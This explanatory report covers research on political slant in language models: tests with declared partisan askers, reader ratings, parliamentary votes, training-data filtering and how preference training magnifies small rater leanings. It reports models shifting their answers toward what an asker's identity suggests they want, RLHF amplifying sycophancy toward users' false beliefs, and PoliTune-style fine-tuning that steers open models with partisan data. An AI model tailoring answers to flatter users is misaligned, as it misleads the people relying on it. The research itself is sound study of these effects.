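When the models had no information about the asker, all six leaned left on all three instruments. On the 500 most partisan Pew questions, they were closer to Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the researchers put one sentence in front of each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." On the Political Compass Test, the same sentence moved every model except GPT-4o to the right of centre. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share of Pew questions on which the models were closer to Democrats rose only to between 85% and 93%.

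Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the lopsided result to the usual test prompt, which they argue already implies a left-leaning questioner. When they asked the models who was likely asking, 94% of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, close to the 87% for a declared progressive.

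The shift is strong evidence because it appeared in all six models and only the asker's identity had changed. The explanation for it is less certain. A model that starts at 75% can rise by only 25 points but fall by 75, so some of the lopsidedness follows from arithmetic. Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models furthest left at the start moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. But six models is a small sample, and because the shift is calculated from the starting score, random error in that score inflates the correlation. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's description of what the asker wants may not be what drives its answers.

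Most users do not state their party, but a chatbot may infer it from earlier conversations. Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy tested this in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP, 2026). In the last days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each person's own account to ask ChatGPT election questions such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?"

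The researchers asked ChatGPT each question four times, twice with its memory of the user on and twice with it off. They repeated each setting to measure how much ChatGPT's answers to the same question differ by chance. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) and were not told whether memory had been on.

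In preliminary results, an answer with memory differed from one without by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. ChatGPT told users outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources.

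This effect is much smaller than the reversals that Törnberg and Schimmel produced. Remembered conversations are a weaker cue than a declared party, and an open question, unlike a multiple-choice item, leaves room for several points of view. The two experiments differ in both respects, so they can't show which matters more. CITP notes that models can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off, so comparing answers with memory on and off may understate the effect of knowing who is asking.

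### Readers and parliaments as yardsticks

Another approach asks readers to rate the slant instead of using a scoring key. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. This agreement makes it less likely that the perceived slant came only from the raters' own partisanship.

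Readers perceived the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. On average, they could not distinguish Google's and DeepSeek's models from neutral. In one typical answer, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers rated the answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, readers found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

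Hall admits that an answer can seem neutral to readers but be factually wrong, or seem slanted but be correct. Perceived slant is a reasonable measure for a question like the death penalty, where people may agree on the facts and still disagree on the answer, but it could penalise a model for giving correct answers about vaccine safety.

Comparing language models with real parties relies less on readers' impressions. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They deleted the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and told each model to vote for or against what remained, with the option to abstain in the Spanish test. Political scientists had already placed most of the parties on an economic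 axis and a cultural one, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts those positions from a party's votes. They then applied it to the language models' votes to estimate where each model falls on the same axes.

In all three countries, the models landed around the economic centre or centre-left and well away from the right-wing conservative parties. They matched Dutch progressive parties only on economics. On a cultural scale where higher numbers mean more traditional views, the models scored about 5 to 6, while those parties score about 1 to 2.

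Chen and colleagues used mostly small or old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama2-7B, so their results may not hold for current chatbots. A model's votes can also reflect a habit with no political content. In the Spanish test, the models formed a nearly straight line across the map, which could happen if they differed mainly in how readily they voted yes. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which compares models on Swiss popular votes, gives a clearer example. Grok and Mistral voted no at similar rates on progressive and conservative proposals, which fits aversion to change better than ideology. If such a model were scored against a parliament, it might seem close to whichever party opposed the most motions.

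### Why two tests of GPT and Grok disagree

The newspaper test came from the Washington Post in June 2026, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results for each model. The Post labelled every answer by whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50%.

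A blogger then reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post mentions 180 labels by the newspaper, or 30 per model, so the gap between Claude and Grok amounts to a single answer. It also quotes the system prompt. The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, to use language for 14-year-olds and not to give "the essay" a title. The blogger removed these conditions step by step. This table gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

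| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One fringe question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. According to The Decoder, only Gemini offered an argument for conquest. There is good reason to exclude the question, because the Post's method counts offering such an argument as balance.

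Some slant remained, however. The blogger also had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, look for subtler preferences in the answers to the remaining questions. They found at least some leftward preference in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. Most of those answers also gave right-leaning arguments serious consideration. The judges came from the same two companies as the models they judged, although they checked each other's scores and the blogger reviewed a sample by hand.

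The Swedish test measured what models write when a user wants help with a text. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) combined 107 political issues, most of them from websites that match Swedish voters with parties, with 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief, a letter to the editor or a tweet. Röttger and colleagues had derived these tasks from real requests to chatbots. Each request had three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea, for a total of 148,302 requests across six models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five grades from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. Human coders had not finished checking a sample of its labels when the study came out.

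The models mostly complied when a request called the proposal good or bad, but they differed when the request was neutral. GPT wrote mainly neutral or balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok wrote mainly one-sided support on 50, but this does not by itself show a lean to the left or right, because some proposals come from the left and others from the right.

The researchers found the direction by averaging each model's texts on an issue into a score from −2 (entirely against) to +2 (entirely for). On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.2 and the other five models averaged about 0. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.5 and the others averaged +0.8. On repealing the law on changing legal gender, Grok scored +1.9 and the others averaged +0.8. Grok also scored higher than the others on banning burqas in public and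 on imprisoning children.

Bruinsma and colleagues also measured each model's average distance from the eight parties in parliament. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but no difference between parties was statistically significant. A Chalmers University of Technology press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), places the models somewhere towards the middle of Swedish politics. The party distances only weakly support that claim because of how the parties were scored. Each party's score on an issue was −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0, so a model that wrote perfectly neutral texts would appear closest to whichever party took the fewest strong positions, whatever those positions were. GPT's closeness to the Social Democrats may reflect little more than this scoring method.

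The format accounts for much of the disagreement over GPT. The Post's 30-word answers left little room for a second side, while the Swedish team allowed up to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. When the blogger lifted the restrictions, GPT-5.5 began to resemble the model in the Swedish study. The scoring probably explains some of the rest, since a text that covers both sides and gently prefers one could still count as neutral in the Swedish study. The country matters too, because an answer that sounds left-wing in the United States may be ordinary in Sweden, which Bruinsma and colleagues note is generally further left on taxes and welfare. They also note that a similar study in the United States found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

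Both tests used Grok 4.3, and their results are compatible. Grok is to the right of its competitors on some issues but is not a right-wing chatbot overall. The Post counted how many answers leaned each way and found that Grok leaned left more often than right, although it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. The Swedish team found Grok more conservative than the other models on migration, crime and gender, but its texts were no closer overall to the centre-right Moderates than to the Social Democrats. Both tests found it on the conservative side of disputes over gender.

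### Preference and bias

A model that favours one side might be biased, or it might have followed the evidence. Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock try to separate the two in a project described in Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*. Viewpoint preference (VP) is a model's tendency to describe certain views, people or institutions more favourably than others. Epistemic integrity (EI) combines several abilities, including fair testing of hypotheses, accurate recall of facts and well-calibrated forecasts. They define ideological bias (IB) as:

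IB = VP × (1 − EI)

If both quantities run from 0 to 1, a model with a strong preference of 0.6 and an integrity of 0.9 has a bias of 0.06. A model with a mild preference of 0.2 and an integrity of 0.3 has a bias of 0.14. The second model is more biased despite its weaker preference, because its preference is based less on evidence.

The formula suits questions that evidence can settle. It works badly for questions of value, because a model with perfect integrity would have a bias of zero even if it always argued against the death penalty. The formula also gives a bias of zero to a model that treats a flat Earth and a round one as equally plausible. The integrity score would have to reveal that failure, so a developer needs to look at both numbers rather than their product.

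Their main test of integrity, the "turnabout test", avoids some of these problems. The researchers give a model two versions of the same material that differ only in their political cues, much as the résumé experiments changed only the name. For example, a model might grade the same mathematical proof twice, once attributed to a left-wing author and once to a right-wing one.

Rozado reported results for thirty models in 2026. When the models judged proofs, computer code, paintings or CVs, they favoured left-leaning people only modestly, and more capable models did so less. When the material itself was political, such as a news article or data on whether a policy had worked, the left-leaning asymmetry was larger and did not shrink in more capable models. Instructions to ignore political cues only partly reduced this asymmetry.

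The results for proofs and code are the easiest to interpret. In some of the political tasks, the researchers changed the source of a claim or the side the outcome favoured. A careful human reader might also trust one source more than another because of its record, or doubt a result that contradicts earlier research. Some of the larger asymmetry could therefore be reasonable, although its consistent direction is still suspicious. Rozado plans to give the same tasks to people for comparison.

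### From slant to intent

Most of these tests show that leading models lean left in the United States, often mildly and not on every subject, but the results do not establish that anyone intended this.

Bayes' rule shows how much a measured slant should change anyone's mind about intent:

odds of intent after the test = odds before × P(slant | intent) / P(slant | no intent)

Suppose a company that wanted a left-leaning model would get one 90% of the time, and a company with no such wish would get one 80% of the time. The ratio of those chances is 1.125, so someone who began 50% sure that a company wanted a left-leaning model should be 53% sure after seeing one. These figures are illustrative, but the real chance of getting a left-leaning model without wanting one is probably high, since Grok and Arya both leaned left in the Post's test against their owners' wishes. The Decoder suggests that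 Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their outputs. If it learned from their outputs, a slant that one company chose could turn up in another company's model by accident.

A slant can arise in several ways without a political aim, including from the training data. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) questioned nine models on 24 contested issues, many of them international disputes. When two countries with different languages were in conflict, the models tended to support the side whose language the researchers used. A company seems to have little reason to want its model to change sides with the language, so the training data is the likelier cause.

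The raters and staff who shape a model can add their own slant without noticing. The LessWrong blogger argues that AI companies' employees are more liberal than the country, and that an answer most Americans would call left-leaning can seem apolitical to them. The blogger also suggests that because racist abuse online often appears alongside praise for mainstream Republicans, safety training that teaches a model to avoid the abuse may also teach it to avoid ordinary conservative positions. Deliberate training would then have an unintended political effect, but the blogger offers no experiment to support this.

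The facts can also support one side more than the other. A model that reports expert opinion on climate change, vaccines or tariffs will sound liberal to many Americans. Parties also change their positions. Support for free trade was common among Republicans before Trump, so a model that consistently supported it would have drifted left on a scale tied to the party's current positions.

An unusual slant is better evidence of deliberate steering than one that nearly every model shares. The Decoder notes that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, exactly matching Musk's public stance, and infers that somebody deliberately intervened. One answer is weak evidence for that inference. The Swedish study found a similar pattern across several issues, and co-author Moa Johansson connects it with Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. That wish and the matching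 results make intent plausible, but they don't show what change produced the results.

DeepSeek is a similar case. Alali and colleagues found that it sided with the Chinese government on all five of their questions about China, while the other models mostly took the opposite side. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also reports that models' ideology tends to resemble their developers', by geography and language. A government order could explain DeepSeek's answers, but so could a large share of Chinese text in its training data.

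Other kinds of evidence bear on intent more directly:

- **Internal documents.** Instructions to raters, scoring rules for training and messages between staff can record what a company was trying to achieve. An instruction to mark down arguments for lower immigration would be close to proof, and no quiz score can replace it. Outsiders seldom see such material unless a company publishes it, an employee leaks it or a court demands it.

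- **Published instructions.** Ceren Budak, a researcher quoted in University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased*, wants companies to make clear what their current value systems are. A published rulebook or system prompt shows what a company admits to wanting. If the rulebook demands balance and the model leans left, the company may have failed or may be hiding something, and the measurement alone cannot tell which.

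- **Before-and-after tests.** A researcher can put the same questions to a model before and after a known change and put them to other models on the same dates. The effect of the change is the model's own shift minus the average shift of the others. Even a poor quiz can work for this, because a flaw that affects both rounds equally cancels out.

Researchers at the think tank Brookings ran something close to a before-and-after test for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*. They gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok's results changed notably as politics in Washington shifted. That makes a general rightward drift in the training data an unlikely explanation for Grok's change. By contrast, comparing the American reader ratings of 2025 with the Swedish texts of 2026 would not show that Grok had moved right, because the questions, country, scoring and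 model version all differ. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded the exact model version and date behind their results because a company can replace a model without changing its name.

A before-and-after test can show that a change caused a shift, but not that the company wanted the shift. The Post's system prompt did not mention politics, yet removing the prompt cut GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers from 80% to 34%. A company that told its chatbot to be brief could produce a similar shift with no political purpose. To show steering, an investigator needs both the measured shift and an instruction, a message or a training rule that reveals its purpose.

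## Choosing and filtering the training data

If outsiders can read a developer's rules for selecting training text, those rules can show what the developer was trying to achieve. Some research groups publish their rules along with the text, but most companies that sell chatbots publish neither.

### From web crawl to training set

Developers start by choosing sources. Many take most of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and add books, news and Wikipedia. Publishers limit this choice when they block the programs that copy their pages.

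Developers then use simple rules to discard menus, placeholder text and pages in the wrong language. Some also use a quality filter, which scores each page by how closely it resembles a reference collection they consider well written. *AboutMe* (2024) examined how such filters treat websites whose owners describe themselves. It found that the choice of reference collection tied "quality" to particular subjects, such as news and media, and so favoured people in some social roles over others. An engineer who picks newspapers as the model of good writing may have no political aim, but still decides whose pages stay in the training data.

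Developers also remove duplicates, so that a text copied across a thousand sites doesn't count a thousand times. How they do this can change the balance of the training data. The developers of FineWeb, a large open dataset, removed duplicates within each crawl of the web but not across crawls. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports 118 million articles from state-owned or state-influenced media in the FineWeb collections. Removing duplicates across all crawls would have left 58 million.

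Weighting determines how much of the training each source supplies. OpenAI published the mix for GPT-3, its 2020 model: 60% filtered Common Crawl text, 22% another web collection, 8% from each of two book collections and 3% Wikipedia. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 many commercial developers disclosed very little about their training data, in some cases not even its size or sources.

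For post-training, the developer adds much smaller sets of example questions and answers. Employees, contractors or other AI models write them following the developer's instructions. These sets are the easiest part of the data to read, but companies rarely release them.

### A word list with side effects

The best-documented case of a filter with unintended social effects comes from C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. To remove offensive language, they filtered out every document that contained any entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list includes the word "sex" and was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

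*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the banned-word list. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the text, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a banned word. When the researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

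The filter was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read a small sample of the removed documents and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage. Most of the sample was therefore the kind of material the filter was meant to catch, but its mistakes disproportionately affected documents about sexual orientation.

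The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. African American English made up only 0.07% of documents in the finished corpus. The removal rates imply that its share would have been about 0.11% without the list. The list made the shortage worse, but most of the shortage had another cause. It could be the dialect's scarcity on the web, the other filters or the dialect classifier, which was trained on tweets and may miss the dialect in longer documents.

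Nothing in this history suggests that anyone wanted these results or measured the effect on different groups beforehand, so the word list was neither steering nor fairness engineering.

Dodge and colleagues advised against word blocklists, and some later open corpora use other methods. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR 22.01, which identifies adult material with a list of about 3.7 million web addresses and domains of the kind schools use to restrict internet access. This method doesn't flag a medical page for containing the word "sex", but it might flag a harmless page on a listed site, and the list includes several social networks. FineWeb's developers published filters that anyone can rerun.

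#### When publishers opt out

A newer side effect comes from publishers' decisions, which the developer doesn't control. Li and colleagues divided the state media in FineWeb's English text into outlets whose editors the state controls, such as Russia's RT, and editorially independent ones, such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share jumped after mid-2024, probably because independent publishers blocked web crawlers while most controlled outlets did not. Publishers that block crawlers to protect their copyright can therefore increase the share of the remaining text that governments control.

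The figures depend partly on classification, since Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. With labels from 2022, the rise is from 33% to 82%. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the effect on an English-language chatbot may be slight. However, state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur web text in the corpus. Enough of such text can affect a model. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which further pre-training on media coordinated by the Chinese state made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

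### Changing the data on purpose

Researchers have also altered training text to see how far a model's politics would move. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued pre-training two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from Reddit and news outlets. They first removed hateful posts. Each Reddit collection held roughly 800,000 to 950,000 short posts, or 33 to 47 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 156 billion tokens in C4.

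Training on left-leaning Reddit posts caused the largest shift, moving RoBERTa's social score on the Political Compass Test from +2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian). Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit posts and 0.64 after training on news. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right, but shifts of that size are hard to distinguish from noise on this test. Training on more text for longer did not produce an extremist model.

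Feng and colleagues then trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for each version. At detecting hate speech against black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 out of 100 and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. At detecting hate speech against white people, the left-leaning news version scored 86.2 and the right-leaning Reddit version scored 86.9. The left-leaning versions were stricter about misinformation from right-leaning media and more lenient toward outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*, while the right-leaning versions did the opposite.

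These differences are small, but a moderation system that used such a model would make its extra mistakes about particular groups. Politics may not explain all of the differences, because the Reddit and news collections also differed in style and subject. Combining the left- and right-leaning versions raised accuracy at detecting misinformation to 90.9%, compared with 88.6% for the best partisan version alone.

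#### Eighty examples

Changing a model after pre-training takes far less text. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI wrote down the positions they wanted GPT-3 to take on eight sensitive topics. For example, they wanted it to treat beauty as subjective, oppose injustice and inequality, and be nonpartisan unless human rights or the law were at stake. A professional writer then wrote answers to 80 questions that followed these positions, each 40 to 340 words long. Seventy questions covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and only ten addressed topics on which the model had done badly.

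Solaiman and Dennison trained GPT-3 models of several sizes on these answers. Human raters, who did not know which model had written a text, scored how well it matched the stated positions on a scale from 1 to 5. For the largest model, the average rose from 2.86 to 3.93 on abuse and violence and from 3.20 to 4.56 on health. Most of the test questions resembled nothing in the training set, so the model had generalized beyond the 80 answers. To check whether well-written training text alone explained the improvement, they also trained copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Those copies became less toxic too, but not by as much.

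The work was partly fairness engineering, since one aim was to reduce stereotypes about race, religion and gender. It was also steering, because Solaiman and Dennison openly chose the values. The ratings measured agreement with those values, not accuracy. They write that "nearly any position could theoretically be supported" in this way.

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) did the same with party politics. They collected posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums. A large open model, Llama3-70B, selected suitable posts and wrote a question to fit each one. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. The same model also wrote about 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning questions, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. One question in the right-leaning set is how the model makes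 sure its sources are credible. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected answer cross-checks several reputable outlets.

Training two smaller models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, took a single graphics processor. Both moved toward the intended political side. After right-leaning training, Mistral called public education "a joke". The size of the shift is less certain, because Agiza and colleagues report it mostly in charts. One of their two measures also relied on GPT-4 to grade answers to just five questions, two of them identical. The steering was imprecise too, since the left-leaning Mistral described itself as a libertarian. Still, the experiment shows that a small team with public data can make an open model express partisan views.

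### Whether a corpus predicts a model's politics

Experiments with added text do not show what an ordinary corpus contains. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They randomly sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset, excluding code and mathematics, and had two AI models label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

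| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

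Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset examined. In a test on news articles, the labelling models missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance could be larger. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also showed a left-leaning imbalance in three of the pre-training datasets.

Filtering does not look like the main source of the imbalance in pre-training data. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated of these datasets, are more lopsided than the two that OLMo 3 used. If filters had created the slant, one would expect the opposite. This does not prove that curation reduced the slant, because the datasets also draw on different sources. The post-training data contains less political content but is much more one-sided.

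To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues gave each dataset a score on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 70 documents in the training data support more welfare spending and 30 oppose it, the data's score on that issue is 0.4. The researchers scored the models on the same issues using 239 statements from European voting guides, asking about each statement 2,160 times in varied wording. The average correlation between a model's scores and those of its training data was 0.88. For OLMo 3's base model, it was above 0.9 before any post-training.

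That figure is based on only eight issues. The pre-training datasets also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say their result is a correlation and does not show that changing the data would change the model proportionately.

Xu and colleagues had the same difficulty with 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They searched five open corpora for relevant documents and compared the documents' stances with the answers of eight models. The answers of two versions of an earlier OLMo model correlated with the stances in their own pre-training corpus at 0.57 and 0.63, and significantly less with the opinions of surveyed Americans. But GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, also matched three of the corpora better than it matched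 public opinion. Web text and language models seem to share similar stances, which makes it hard to attribute a model's answers to any one corpus.

Evidence on post-training data is mixed. Xu and colleagues found no significant link between this data and the models' stances, but Ceron and colleagues found a correlation as high as 0.96. The link may also depend on the subject, since *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) attributes models' bias between countries to post-training rather than pre-training.

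### What an outsider can check

Suppose a chatbot seldom gives conservative arguments about immigration. The web text it learned from may have contained few of them, conservative publishers may have blocked crawlers, a quality filter may have favored pages that read like newspaper articles, or somebody may have deleted conservative websites from the training data. Only the deletion would clearly be steering, but all four could produce the same chatbot. If the data and filters are secret, an outsider cannot determine the cause from the chatbot's answers.

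If a corpus is open, an outsider can search for the missing websites, read the filter's rules and compare the text before and after each step, as Dodge and colleagues did with C4. A researcher with enough computing power can also train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and measure the difference. A developer who dislikes a website's politics can still hide that motive by labeling the site "low quality". But if the rule is public, anyone can check whether it also removes equally bad pages with opposing politics.

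Companies may have reasons not to release a whole corpus, including copyright and competition. Xu and colleagues instead suggest a datasheet that lists sources, filtering methods and known biases, along with laws that require independent audits. The small post-training sets would be easier to publish and probably more revealing. Solaiman and Dennison published their value positions and many details of their method, but they could not share the 70 broad questions and answers because of OpenAI's data policy. The whole set of 80 was at most 27,000 words, which one person could read in an afternoon.

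## How preference training moves a model's political positions

People who write example answers for post-training can control the political content of each one, as Solaiman and Dennison did with their 80 examples. Developers also train assistants on raters' choices between answers, and the political effect of those choices is harder to predict. In theory, a slight political lean among the raters can become a strong one in the assistant.

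### From comparisons to a score

Suppose an assistant already trained on example answers writes two replies, A and B, that take opposite sides on "Should immigration be reduced?" A rater picks the better reply, and a reward model learns from many such choices to give every reply a score, r.

Developers usually connect the scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

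P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. If a share P of raters prefers A, the gap that fits is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The developer then trains the assistant to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(assistant, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero if they have not moved at all. The penalty weight β determines how much reward the assistant must gain to justify a given move. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that without the penalty, the best strategy is always to give the highest-scoring answer, even if only 51% of raters preferred it. With the penalty, the best solution gives each answer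 a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(r/β)

### How 55% becomes 88%

If 55% of raters prefer stance A, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. When A and B are the only possible answers, training multiplies the odds of A by e^(gap/β), where β is the penalty weight. If β is 0.1, that is e², or about 7.4. A model that gave stance A 50% of the time before training ends at odds of 7.4 to 1, or about 88% of the time.

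This table shows how often the model gives stance A after training, for the same 55% of raters:

| Penalty weight | Started at 10% | Started at 50% | Started at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 55% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 98% | almost 100% |

The model reproduces the raters' 55% only if the penalty weight is 1 and the starting model had no preference. Xiao and colleagues show that any starting preference distorts the result, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. When the starting model almost never gives one of the answers, training can nearly eliminate a view that many raters hold. The researchers call this "preference collapse".

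The calculation assumes that the two answers differ only in stance, that the reward model recovers the 55% exactly and that training continues until it reaches the best solution. In practice, answers also differ in length, tone and accuracy, which may matter more to raters than stance, and developers often stop training early. The penalty weight means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the weight. The calculation does not require partisan raters, because the formula gives the same gap whether 55% of raters always choose A or each rater chooses A slightly more often than B.

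Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend the argument to any number of answers. They prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, the trait correlates with higher values of e^(r/β). A model that almost always or almost never shows the trait will usually change little. But with a light penalty, a few answers with extremely high scores can make a trait more common even if answers with that trait score worse on average. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreeing with a user's false beliefs above correcting them, and the assistants' behaviour shifted accordingly. So raters who slightly prefer agreeable answers could produce much of the sycophancy that Törnberg and Schimmel found in political tests.

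### What happens in actual training runs

In experiments, preference training moves models' positions less than the formula allows. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 topics. Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 points, most of it in the first tenth of that stage. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, instead raised its support for immigration by 15 points. The makers of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

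Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal. That description fits abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points in the runs they tabulate, but it understates the change on climate change, where one method raised support by 27 points. They attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style and seldom in stance.

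To test this, they generated opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answer was always preferred, direct preference optimization, which adjusts the assistant without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 53 points. Proximal policy optimization, which uses a reward model and the penalty described above, still left the stance almost unchanged. The stance moved further when the penalty weight was smaller, as the formula predicts. Training can therefore lead to the 88% in the example when the raters' choices clearly involve a stance and the penalty is light. Many real runs meet neither condition.

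Supervised fine-tuning also seems to matter most in at least one leading commercial model family. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers trained the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only on example answers. On tests of safety, refusals and cheating, these models scored very close to the released versions, which had gone through further training. The tests were not political, and the researchers do not extend the finding to other companies' models.

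### Slant in reward models

The formula shows how training can magnify a reward gap, but not where the gap comes from. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked for a political gap in three open reward models that developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. All three reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the larger models showed larger gaps.

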